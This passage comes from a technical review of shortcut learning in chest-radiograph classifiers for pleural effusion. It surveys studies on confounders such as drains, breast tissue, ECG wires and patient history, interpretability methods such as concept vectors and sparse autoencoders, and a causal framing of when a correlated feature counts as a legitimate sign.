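| Films redrawn in the other view added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

These figures come from a separate set of training runs, so the top row does not match the 11% and 47% in the audit. At the strongest level, the results for the biased films also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points.

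Only the redrawn films kept the change rate low at every level. The team used one version of RadCF to make the training films and another for the audit, so that a classifier could not pass just by fitting one generator's edits, but the two versions may share some flaws. The retrained classifier was not clearly better at finding fluid. At the strongest level, its AUC on real films was 0.712, compared with 0.703 before retraining.

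### Breast tissue

Breast tissue could mislead an effusion classifier by whitening the lower lungs, as fluid does, or by revealing the patient's sex. Researchers have also suspected that this tissue hides disease, making classifiers less accurate for women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this by cropping the lower two fifths of each film to remove the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them remained.

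Other results also suggested that anatomy was not the main cause. Pneumothorax classifiers did better for men on NIH films, even when the team trained them only on women, but did better for women on CheXpert films. When the team tested classifiers across the two datasets, large gaps between the sexes appeared only on NIH test films, whichever dataset the classifiers were trained on. Anatomical differences between men and women should be similar at the two hospitals, so something else about the data must have contributed.

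A few patients could have dominated the results, since CheXpert includes up to 89 films of one patient and the NIH collection up to 184. Weng and colleagues therefore kept only one film per patient, choosing one with the disease where possible. The gaps persisted, but the AUC rose considerably, especially on NIH films. The team took the rise as evidence that many "no finding" labels were wrong, partly because a labelling program can misread "no change from previous" as a healthy result. The sampling rule may also have made the task easier. It counts patients as healthy only if none of their films is labelled positive for the disease, and such patients are probably easier to tell apart from sick ones.

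These experiments measure differences in accuracy, so they do not show whether a classifier mistakes breast tissue for fluid. Cropping out the breasts would be a poor test, because it also removes the costophrenic angles and much of the diaphragm. A better test would lighten or darken only the breast shadow and leave the angles unchanged.

### Chest drains

Chest drains correlate with the effusion label because doctors use them to treat large effusions and take more films while the drain is in place. Networks also recognise drains easily. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), a network detected standard chest tubes with an AUC of 0.977 and pigtail catheters (thinner drains with a curled tip) with an AUC of 0.987.

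Much of the direct evidence that classifiers use drains concerns pneumothorax, which doctors also treat with drains. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CheXpert films. Each test set had 300 films with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. The AUC was 0.85 when every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On NIH films, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66.

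Some of this gap could arise because patients with drains have more obvious disease. The test sets also had no films with a drain but no pneumothorax, which are most likely to expose the shortcut. Pérez-García and colleagues produced such films by editing, and their classifier wrongly classified most of them as showing a pneumothorax. Reliance on drains does not seem inevitable, however, since the pneumothorax classifier in the 2020 study performed about equally well on films without chest tubes.

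### How slice discovery found drains and ECG wires

An auditor can compare films with and without a drain only after thinking of drains as a possible confounder. Slice discovery can suggest confounders that nobody has listed, by searching for groups of similar images (slices) on which a classifier does unusually well or badly. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a four-step version of it to look for the cause of performance gaps between the sexes that breast tissue had not explained.

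1. Run the films through the classifier and record its internal features.
2. Condense the features to 128 numbers with an extra layer. The team trained this layer on the same diagnosis, so that it would keep the information that matters to the prediction.
3. Group films with similar numbers, keeping those with the disease separate from those without it. The grouping method, a Gaussian mixture model, treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters.
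4. Rank the groups by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0).

Unlike the AUC, the Brier score can be computed within a slice in which every patient has the disease. Suppose one such slice has three films, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Its Brier score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02. Another slice, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, has a score of about 0.50. A person then looks at the films in each slice to see what they have in common.

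For pneumothorax, the share of films with a drain differed between the best and worst slices. According to the written results, the worst slice of patients with the disease had more drains than average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the classifier used drains as a shortcut. This is probably a slip, because the classifier gave higher scores to films with drains in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

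The drain shortcut could also explain why the sex gap reversed between datasets. Among NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had a drain, so the shortcut would help the classifier detect more of the men's cases. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common in men and women with a pneumothorax. Among patients without a pneumothorax, however, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain, so the shortcut would cause more false positives in men. A rule based only on whether a drain was present would have an AUC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert.

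Olesen and colleagues tested this explanation by making drains equally common in the male and female test patients. The difference in AUC between the sexes was highly significant before balancing (p < 0.001) but not after (p > 0.1). A gap too small to reach significance could remain, and the slices also differed in patients' other diseases. People without medical training provided some of the drain labels. Still, the balancing experiment tests the cause much better than the slices alone, which only suggested a possible cause.

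For atelectasis, the best and worst slices seemed to differ in how many films showed the wires of an electrocardiogram (ECG), which monitors the heart. The researchers had not expected this possible confounder, and they labelled 100 films from each slice to check for the difference.

| Patients | Films with ECG wires, best slice | Films with ECG wires, worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
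| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

The classifier did well on patients with atelectasis who had monitoring wires and badly on patients without atelectasis who had them, as we would expect if wires raise the score. But monitored patients are also more likely to have a bedside film, so the classifier may have been responding to the view position or to something else about very ill patients. Removing the wires from the films, or comparing AP films with and without them, would help separate these explanations.

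Neither experiment tested effusion, but Fathi and colleagues studied a CheXpert effusion classifier that detected more effusions in films with a support device than in films without one. The two groups of films may also have differed in the amount of fluid, and the comparison does not separate drains from other devices. An auditor could test drains directly by comparing films with fluid and a drain, fluid only, a drain only, and neither, and then editing out only the drain.

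### Medical history

Pleural effusions often recur, particularly in patients with heart failure or cancer, so a patient's history helps predict whether the next film will show one. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used MIMIC-CXR and the hospital's records to train models that predict a film's labels from the discharge summaries of earlier admissions, without the image or any notes from the current admission. The AUC for effusion was 0.745.

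The team also trained a simpler program that only counted words, to see which words were most informative. The ten most important words for effusion included "thoracentesis" (draining the fluid through a needle), "lasix" (a drug that removes excess fluid), "tube" and "pleurx" (a drain that patients can keep at home). These words are only indirect evidence about drains, because a patient who once had a tube may no longer have one on the later film.

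An image classifier has no access to a patient's notes, but the history recorded in them may have left visible traces, such as a scarred pleura, an enlarged heart or a drain. Wang and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on the images and compared its results for patients with a low, medium or high probability of effusion, as estimated from their notes. The results in the table use one threshold for all patients, set to give 95% specificity overall.

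| Probability of effusion from earlier notes | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.942 | 39.1% | 98.4% |
| Middle half | 0.909 | 54.7% | 95.7% |
| Highest quarter | 0.876 | 69.0% | 86.9% |

The classifier gave higher scores to patients with a suggestive history, whether or not the current film had a reported effusion. Among patients with no reported effusion, it falsely flagged 13.1% of the quarter with the most suggestive histories and 1.6% of the quarter with the least. The classifier could produce this pattern by using traces of the patient's history, by mistaking old scarring for fluid, or by detecting small effusions that the report did not mention.

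Wang and colleagues then tried to control for the information in the notes. They matched each film with an effusion to one without, choosing patients with nearly the same probability of effusion based on their notes. The notes could no longer be used to separate the two groups, and the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.85 for effusion and from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax.

Their other method kept all the films but changed how much each one counted. If Y is the label and C is the probability from the notes, the weight of a film is

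w = P(Y) / P(Y | C)

About 23% of the films in the study had a positive effusion label. If a patient's notes gave an 80% probability of effusion, a film with an effusion would have a weight of 0.23/0.80, or about 0.29, and a film without one would have a weight of 0.77/0.20, or 3.85. Films whose label was unlikely given the notes therefore count for more, and history no longer predicts the label. With this weighting, performance fell less, and the fall was statistically significant for only six of the 13 labels.

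The matched test is harder because it keeps nearly all the films with an effusion but discards many of the easiest films without one. The remaining negative films come from patients whose history suggested fluid. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AUC may be lower because the classifier relies on visual confounders associated with the patient's history, or because the remaining negative films are harder to read. They cannot separate these explanations because they did not link the notes to particular features of the images.

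A classifier that looked only for fluid would also do worse if more of the negative films showed scarring, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.85 does not measure how much of the classifier's performance came from shortcuts. The 0.85 does show that the classifier uses much more than the history in these notes. An auditor could look for drains, scars and enlarged hearts in the matched films, then test whether the false alarms depend on any of them.

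### The wording of a question

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image, so it can also take a shortcut by guessing from the question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems whose weights anyone can download on 2,548 yes-or-no questions based on MIMIC-CXR. Five of the systems received the image and the question, two received only the question, and one was an ordinary image classifier.

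A medical language model that never saw the images answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, better than two of the five systems that did see them. On a set of 452 questions from MS-CXR, where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". A high score on such a set is weak evidence that a system can detect disease, because always answering "yes" would score 100%.

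The team tested whether the systems used the image by keeping the question and swapping in another patient's film. They took the share of correct answers that changed when the new film had the opposite label and subtracted the share that changed when it had the same label. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, the shares were 48.4% and 25.7%, a difference of 22.7 percentage points. The difference would be 100 points for a system that always answered correctly and 0 for one that ignored the image.

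LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, scored 0 because it answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 1.4, so its answers changed about as often when the new film had the same label as when it had the opposite label. The other three vision-language models and the image classifier used the image, but for roughly half of the films they had answered correctly, they gave the same answer when the new film had the opposite label. On questions that require the image, the best vision-language model, Google's Gemma-4-26B, beat the medical language model by only 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The study did not include closed commercial models, so these figures may not apply to them.

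Even when a system uses the image, it may not use the part that shows the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region a radiologist had marked and counted how many correct answers changed. For effusion, covering it changed 25.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers but only 5.9% of Gemma-4-26B's. These estimates come from at most 100 films for each finding. Some patients had more than one marked region, and the test covered only one at a time, so fluid on the other side could remain visible. If Gemma-4-26B still answered "yes" with all the fluid covered, it might be using a drain, the view position or its general tendency to say "yes" to that question. An auditor would have to change each of these separately to find out.

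## Can the features inside a classifier be named in clinical terms?

Researchers can name some of the features inside a chest radiograph classifier in clinical terms. So far, most of the names refer to a diagnosis, such as a right-sided effusion, or a device, such as a drain, and few refer to a sign, such as a blunted costophrenic angle. Even a correctly named feature may not affect the classifier's output, so an auditor still has to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

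### Concept vectors

A clinical idea seldom corresponds to just one of a network's internal features. More often it raises some and lowers others, so researchers represent it as a direction, which they call a concept vector. To find the direction for "blunted angle", an auditor can average the internal features over films with a blunted angle, subtract the average over films with a sharp one, and scale the difference to a length of 1. If *v* is the result, the derivative of the logit *z* along it is

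S = Σₖ (∂z/∂hₖ) vₖ

S measures how fast the logit z rises as the internal features hₖ move towards the concept. When only one final layer lies between the features and the logit, ∂z/∂hₖ is the weight wₖ, so S is the same for every image.

Suppose a network has two internal features, one that rises with blunting and one that rises when there is a chest drain. They average 1.0 and 0.7 in films with a blunted angle, and 0.2 and 0.1 in films with a sharp one. The difference is (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. A classifier with weights (2.25, 0) uses only the angle and one with weights (0, 3) uses only the drain, but both have a derivative of 1.8 along this direction (2.25 × 0.8 and 3 × 0.6). The "blunted angle" direction is partly a drain direction, because films with a blunted angle had more drains. If the auditor makes drains equally common in the two groups, the direction becomes (1,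 0) and the derivatives are 2.25 and 0.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) recommends computing a concept vector from images of a single class. For effusion, that could mean comparing blunted and sharp costophrenic angles only among films that show fluid.

Another common method trains a linear classifier to separate films with the sign from films without it, and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. This detects the sign well but does not always give a good concept vector. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the weights favour directions with little unrelated variation, and the features may move in a different direction when the sign appears. They compared this method with the difference of averages on photographs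 of birds in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird. They used each method to find a direction for the background, and trained final layers not to respond to it. Accuracy in the worst group was about 90% with the difference of averages and about 80% with the classifier's weights.

### Building the directions from text

Collecting example films for every idea takes a lot of expert time. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replaced the films with sentences. They used BiomedCLIP, a network that converts medical images and text into comparable lists of numbers. If t(c) is its list for the sentence *c*, the concept vector is

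v = M t(c)

where M is a linear map from BiomedCLIP's numbers to the classifier's internal features. To fit M, they passed the same radiographs through both networks and penalised the mismatch. They also trained a map in the other direction and required a sentence's numbers to survive the round trip, because the classifier itself cannot process text.

The classifier was a network trained on MIMIC-CXR to recognise five labels. For each label, the team ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their derivative. The concept relevance score is the share of the top 50 sentences that they judged to be related to the label. They then trained a second classifier after removing every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, so that atelectasis always came with a tube, pacemaker or other device.

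| Label | AUC, standard | Relevance, standard | AUC, biased | Relevance, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Edema | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| No finding | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The method detected the planted shortcut. For the biased classifier, 44 of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis mentioned a support device, compared with 13 for the standard one. Testing accuracy alone could have missed the shortcut, since the biased classifier's AUC for atelectasis was 0.81 on test images with the same bias.

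The perfect score of 1.00 for effusion does not show that the classifier uses a meniscus or a blunted angle, because a sentence counts as relevant if it simply states the diagnosis. A sentence can also mention a sign and a confounder together. One of the top five sentences for atelectasis in the standard classifier mentions a new pigtail catheter, a smaller effusion and atelectasis, and its high rank could be due to any of them. An auditor would do better to write short phrases that each name one thing, such as "blunted costophrenic angle" or "chest tube", and compare their derivatives.

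It is also unclear why 13 device sentences ranked so highly in the standard classifier. The classifier may have used devices, which are common in hospital films, but Nicolson and colleagues note that an imperfect map or noise in the gradient could also produce irrelevant sentences. But the method has found flaws that its users did not plant themselves. In a competition on photograph classifiers, it identified all four flaws that the organisers had kept secret.

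A related method, CoCoX, builds counterfactuals from concepts instead of pixels. It looks for the concepts that would have to be added to or removed from an image's internal representation for the classifier to change its answer. *Explaining Chest X-Ray Pathology Models Using Textual Concepts* (Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler, 2024) takes these concepts from radiology reports and uses an existing network for images and text, so it needs no annotated examples. The paper reports that the explanations for three common chest conditions were meaningful and faithful to the disease. However, an explanation can fit the disease without fitting the classifier, particularly when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

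### How a sparse autoencoder works

Auditors can use concept vectors to test only the concepts they think of. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features for someone to name afterwards. It addresses superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has internal units by giving each concept its own combination of units. A single unit may therefore respond to several unrelated things.

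In *MedSAE* (2025), Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues use the standard form. An encoder turns the internal features *h* into a longer list *a*, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from it:

a = ReLU(W_e(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_d a + b

Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

The first part of the loss penalises information lost in rebuilding *h*. The second penalises activity, so most entries of *a* are zero for any one image. Each entry is a sparse feature, and its value aⱼ is the activation. Column *j* of W_d is the direction dⱼ that the feature adds to *h* when active, much like a concept vector without a name. Some versions drop the second part of the loss and keep only the largest few activations.

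Renzulli and colleagues applied this to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest radiographs and their reports, using films from CheXpert. They expanded its 512 internal features into 8,192 sparse ones, of which about 16 were active for a typical film. The sparse features preserved 98% of the variation in the original 512, although 30% were never active.

Accurate reconstruction does not show that sparse features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on CT and MRI slices and used an untrained network with random weights as a control. The autoencoders explained up to 91.5% of the variation in the untrained network's features, but the sparse features identified anatomy with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.65. With two trained networks, the best sparse features retained at least 90%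 of the original AUC of about 0.91.

### How sparse features get their names

To name a sparse feature, researchers usually collect the images that activate it most strongly and ask a model that handles images and text what they have in common. Renzulli and colleagues used Google's MedGemma. To test each name, they gave it to MedGemma with a mixture of images and asked the model to pick out the ones that matched. Half of the images activated the feature, so guessing would be right half the time.

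This produced 21 distinct names with an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for MedCLIP's original features. But there were far more sparse features to choose from. About 5,700 were active at least once, compared with 512 original features, so if the team tested them all, the proportion was roughly 0.4% in both cases. However, the 21 excludes duplicate names, and across all the features tested, the sparse ones had high scores more often. Their correlations were also slightly more concentrated on single diagnoses. The entropy, a measure of spread, fell from 2.38 to 2.25 bits, while an even spread over 14 labels would give 3.8 bits.

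Five of the 21 names describe an effusion, with accuracies of 70% to 75%. They include its side or size, or describe it as possibly loculated (trapped in pockets), but none refers to the costophrenic angle, the meniscus or the outline of the diaphragm. An auditor can therefore infer from the names that MedCLIP represents effusions, but not which evidence it uses to recognise them. Several other names combine disease with equipment, such as a pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". MedGemma could match such a name to the right images from the tubes alone.

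The check was also not independent, because MedGemma both wrote the names and tested them. Wesp and colleagues reduced this problem by running the naming and the judging separately, though they used MedGemma for both. In the judging step, MedGemma was given five descriptions and had to select the one written for the feature. It selected correctly for 70 of 100 features from a biomedical network and 83 of 100 from a general-purpose one. Guessing would be expected to get 20 of 100 right.

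That test was fairly easy. The team selected the 100 most coherent features from each network, and the wrong answers described randomly chosen features, which might involve a different part of the body. The judge also saw the same images that were used to produce the name, so success shows only that the description fits those images, and the feature may respond to something else in new ones. The dataset excluded disease, and no clinician checked the names. A test for effusion would need much closer alternatives, such as a meniscus, a thickened pleura and the lower edge of a breast.

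CXR-LanIC goes further towards explaining diagnoses but does not yet name the features it finds. Tang and colleagues trained 100 transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but rebuild one network's features from another's. They narrowed 1.5 million candidate patterns to about 5,000, including 600 for the pleura, 400 for devices and 500 for image artefacts. The paper gives "blunting of costophrenic angle" as an example of a possible name, but its patterns "currently lack natural language descriptions". The team planned to have a language model name them and radiologists check the explanations.

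CXR-LanIC is also unsuitable for auditing an image classifier for two reasons. First, its transcoders take the report's text as input along with the image, so a pattern might respond to the word "effusion" in the report instead of fluid on the film. Second, the final prediction comes from a new classifier built on the patterns. The new classifier's weights show exactly how it combines them, but the original classifier may combine the same information differently.

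### Can a language model pick out the spurious features?

An auditor with thousands of sparse features needs a quick way to find the suspicious ones. Fel and colleagues gave this task to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, in a test on pneumothorax. They trained a final layer on 1,152 CheXpert films, half with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. The features came from RAD-DINO, an existing radiograph network that they kept frozen.

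A sparse autoencoder produced 12,288 features. The team kept the 120 that best separated films with a pneumothorax from films without one. For each, the language model saw the five films that activated it most strongly, with the active areas highlighted, and rated it from 0 to 10. It did not see the drain labels. The team tried two prompts:

- One prompt disclosed that every positive training film had a drain, and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. It picked out 24 features with a score of 8 or more.
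- The other never mentioned drains. It listed the known signs of pneumothorax and asked whether the feature marked something else that might go with the label. It picked out 38 features, including 18 of the same ones.

Both sets included a feature that marked a drain crossing the lung. The general prompt also found features for ECG leads, lettering and image edges, which is useful because an auditor may not have suspected them.

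The team then used the selected features to estimate the directions in which films with and without suspicious cues differed, and retrained the final layer with a penalty for responding to those directions. Before retraining, the classifier's accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. The same kind of final layer trained on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%, good evidence that the language model had picked out features related to the shortcut. The eight directions estimated from either prompt's features captured about 98% of the length of the drain direction computed from real drain labels, whereas eight random directions would capture about 10%.

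A result of 56% is still poor, since guessing would give 50%. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so the 95% interval for one such result runs from about 37% to 73%. The penalty removed much of the harm from the shortcut, but it did not produce a reliable detector of pneumothorax.

The process depended on drain labels in two places, although the team calls it autonomous. The 600 films used to estimate the directions had equal numbers of patients with and without drains for each diagnosis, and the team chose the settings based on accuracy in the worst-performing group. An auditor who did not know the shortcut could not balance the films or choose the settings this way.

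The improvement also applies to the selected features as a group, so it does not show that each rating was right. Five strongly activating films may misrepresent what a feature does in the other films. Effusion would probably be harder to rate than pneumothorax, because a highlighted patch over the lower outer chest could mark fluid, a drain or breast tissue. A radiologist should check a sample of the ratings, including those for features that the language model rated as genuine evidence of disease.

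### Looking for a shortcut without a list of names

Activation maximisation dispenses with both names and example films. It starts from an arbitrary image *x* and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the response *s* of a chosen output or internal feature:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ ∂s/∂xₜ

Here γ is the step size. Without further constraints, the result is usually fine-grained noise that strongly activates the network but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore blur or shift the image between steps, or penalise abrupt changes in brightness, to keep it closer to a real picture.

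On photographs, activation maximisation can expose a shortcut. The images Fel and colleagues generated for their biased bird classifier mostly showed branches and water, and after the correction they showed birds. The method worked much less well for Carloni's sex classifier, where the generated images were abstract and grew harder to read with further training. Constraints designed around the regular layout of medical images did not solve the problem, and Carloni concluded that simple activation maximisation was not sufficient for understanding such networks. A sex classifier may still use the breast shadow even if no breast appears in the generated image.

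Clustering heatmaps is another way to look for unknown shortcuts. SpRAy makes a heatmap for every image, compares every pair, and groups the similar ones. A person then inspects the groups, in the hope that each reflects a different way of reaching the answer. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets, none of them chest radiographs. In most versions of the datasets, a confounder matched the label in about 98% of the images in at least one class, and each rare combination of confounder and label had only ten of the 1,000 images.

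SpRAy worked very well when the confounder was the brightness of the background behind a coloured square. It did much worse on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, where the confounder was how opaque a watermark was. In one version, only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to a rare group belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the confounder was gender, it produced no usable groups and often sorted the photographs by background colour instead.

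That last result would have misled an auditor looking for the main shortcut, though it may not be a complete failure, because background colour could have been a second, accidental shortcut. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and outlined the groups by hand, after trying many settings. They doubted that someone who did not already know the confounder could have found the same groups. MIMIC-CXR has many more images of most rare combinations, which should help, but sex shows in several places on a radiograph and so resembles the hardest case they tested.

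The study also compared ways of correcting a shortcut. The most consistent method generated edited images that changed the classifier's answer, used a separate network to check whether the correct answer had changed too, and retrained the classifier on the images where it had not. This method did not use SpRAy's groups or concept vectors. On the hair task, average accuracy across the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 72.7% to 79.1% in one version and from 76.2% to 87.2% in the other. The checking network was trained on balanced data and used in place of an expert, so the results assume that the expert can recognise an edit that leaves the true class unchanged.

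### When a named feature does not affect the output

A sparse feature can be active and correctly named and still have no effect on the classifier's answer. If the autoencoder was trained on the features just before the final layer, the logit is

z = Σⱼ aⱼ(w·dⱼ) + constant + remainder

where w·dⱼ is the derivative of the logit along the feature's direction, and the remainder comes from whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Each sparse feature therefore contributes its activation multiplied by that derivative. Suppose the final layer has weights of 4 and −3, and a film activates three sparse features.

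| Name of sparse feature | Activation | Direction | Derivative | Contribution to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-sided effusion | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Chest drain | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Sharp costophrenic angle | 0.2 | (0, 1) | −3 | −0.6 |

The effusion feature is by far the most active, so it would probably come first in a list of what the network detected in the film. But the classifier does not use it, and the logit of 1.4 comes mainly from the drain.

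Setting an activation to zero and recomputing the logit shows whether the classifier uses that feature. Fel and colleagues describe this kind of deletion and a variant that substitutes the value from another example, which is less likely to create a combination the network has never seen. The auditor should keep the remainder fixed and compare the change in the logit with the change from deleting other features of similar size. The auditor should also delete features with overlapping names together, such as the five for effusion in MedCLIP, because each may contribute only a little.

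Deleting an attribute in an earlier layer is less conclusive. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, the formula for erasing an attribute, in the middle of a bird classifier during training. A linear layer could then barely recover the background at that point (AUC 0.59), but a nonlinear network still could (AUC above 0.98), and two layers later a linear one could again. If erasing an attribute seems not to change the output, the auditor should therefore check that later layers cannot recover it.

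Deleting a feature shows that the classifier uses it, but not that its name is right. To test both, the auditor has to edit the radiograph as well. Suppose erasing only the drain from the film in the table reduces the drain feature's activation from 0.5 to 0 and the logit from 1.4 to −0.8. The auditor then reruns the edited film with that activation held at 0.5, and the logit rises to 1.2. The feature therefore responds to the drain and accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 points by which the drain raised the logit. If erasing the drain had left the activation at 0.5, the name would have been wrong, however well it matched the feature's top five films.

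## When is a correlated feature a clinical sign, and when is it a shortcut?

An auditor who has shown that a classifier uses a chest drain or an enlarged heart still has to decide whether it should. That depends on why the feature is correlated with pleural effusion and on what the classifier is for. The auditor can't learn either from testing the classifier, because a valid clinical sign and a feature that only reflects hospital routine can change its output equally.

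### A causal graph for effusion

A causal graph for pleural effusion could have these arrows, each running from a cause to a direct effect:

- Age and sex affect which diseases a patient gets, such as heart failure, cancer or pneumonia. They also affect the image directly, for example through the breast shadow and the rib cartilages.
- Disease can cause fluid to collect. It also affects the image in other ways, such as an enlarged heart or a tumour.
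- Fluid whitens the lung on the image and blunts the costophrenic angle.
- Fluid leads doctors to insert a drain. The drain appears on the image and reduces the fluid on later films.
- Fluid and disease both affect view position, which changes how everything else on the image looks.
- The radiologist writes a report from the image, and a program turns the report into a label. The radiologist may also know about the disease and the drain, so both can affect the label without passing through the image.

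A causal graph can't contain a loop, so "fluid" has to be two variables here: earlier fluid, which leads to the drain, and present fluid, which the drain reduces.

Researchers' own graphs are much simpler. In Xing and colleagues' graph, age affects effusion, effusion affects view position, and all three affect the image, as does sex. In the graph from *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026), age affects effusion, both affect lung volume, and sex affects only the image. Neither graph has an arrow from effusion to a drain, so neither would help an auditor reason about drains.

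The fuller graph sorts the features of a film into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Why it goes with the effusion label |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the fluid | Meniscus, blunted angle, hidden diaphragm, grey veil | Fluid absorbs X-rays and takes up space |
| Effects of treatment | Chest drain | Doctors treat patients who have fluid |
| Causes of disease, and their other effects | Age, sex, enlarged heart, tumour | Some patients are more likely to develop fluid |
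| Acquisition and reporting | View position, scanner, lettering, a radiologist's habits | Staff film and describe sick patients differently |

### Are only the effects of the fluid legitimate?

A classifier should use only what the fluid itself does to the film, and any other correlated feature is a shortcut. Allowing every effect of the fluid would be too broad, because the drain and the bedside film are also effects of the fluid in the graph. Both depend on somebody's decision, so whether fluid leads to them varies with local practice, whereas fluid blunts the costophrenic angle at every hospital.

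Even this version doesn't clearly classify an enlarged heart as a sign or a shortcut. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect, so a large heart makes an effusion more likely without being an effect of it. A radiologist looking at a faint haze over both lungs would reasonably take heart size into account. But a classifier that relies on heart size may underrate effusions caused by cancer or pneumonia.

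This danger would be limited if a large heart added only a modest, fixed amount to the logit. Adding 0.5 raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but raises one of 98% only to 99%. An auditor could test the classifier by widening the heart in films whose costophrenic angles are plainly sharp. If the classifier then reports an effusion, it is detecting heart failure instead of fluid.

The drain is an easier case once the label is defined. Suppose fluid remains in 60 of every 100 films with a drain and is present in 20 of every 100 without one. The odds of fluid are then six times as high with a drain, so using the drain as a feature improves the AUC on a set that includes both kinds of film. But a doctor checking whether drainage has worked looks only at patients with drains. The drain adds the same amount to all their scores, so it can't separate the 60 films with fluid from the 40 without. If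 the label meant that the patient had ever had an effusion, the drain would be excellent evidence.

The rule also excludes features that are not themselves evidence of fluid but help a reader interpret the evidence. Breast tissue whitens the lower lung, so a classifier that recognises it can avoid mistaking it for fluid. View position also helps because it determines which signs of fluid to expect. An auditor can distinguish this use of view position from a shortcut by changing the view on films without fluid and checking that the score stays low in both views.

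Age is harder to classify, because it can be both a real risk factor and a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, studied this in effusion classifiers trained on NIH images, where the mean age was 51.3 for patients with an effusion and 48.2 for those without. They trained 125 versions of the classifier, varying how much the training encouraged or discouraged encoding age. Then they checked whether the versions that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

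In the original data this correlation was weak (0.22). It rose to 0.67 when the team dropped patients to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, and was not significant when they balanced the ages. How well a model encoded age was a poor guide to how much age affected its predictions. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, the odds of a positive prediction for patients with the same diagnosis changed by roughly 2% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training on the skewed data.

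Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a classifier less fair without considerably improving its performance, and leave users to decide how much improvement is considerable. By this definition, the same classifier could have a shortcut at one hospital and not at another. They also warn of stereotyping, in which a classifier gives a real risk factor too much weight at the expense of direct evidence. An auditor needs to know how much weight the risk factor should have to recognise stereotyping.

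### How much should sex count?

Suppose that 30% of the men who have a chest film at some hospital have an effusion, and 20% of the women. A sign appears in 80% of patients with fluid and 20% of those without, whatever their sex. It is four times as common in patients with fluid, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds of fluid once the sign is known:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

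When the sign is present, the odds that a man has fluid rise from 0.43 (0.30/0.70) to 1.71, a probability of 63%. For a woman, they rise from 0.25 (0.20/0.80) to 1, a probability of 50%. Counting patients gives the same probabilities. Among 1,000 men, the sign appears in 240 with fluid and 140 without. Among 1,000 women, it appears in 160 with fluid and 160 without. A classifier that ignored sex would give everyone with the sign a probability of 400/700, or 57%.

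On the logit scale, the correct adjustment for a man compared with a woman is ln(1.71), or 0.54. An auditor can compare this with the change in the logit when a radiograph is edited to change the patient's apparent sex from female to male. If the logit rises by 1.5, the classifier gives sex more weight than the hospital's rates justify, unless the edit has also changed how clearly the fluid shows.

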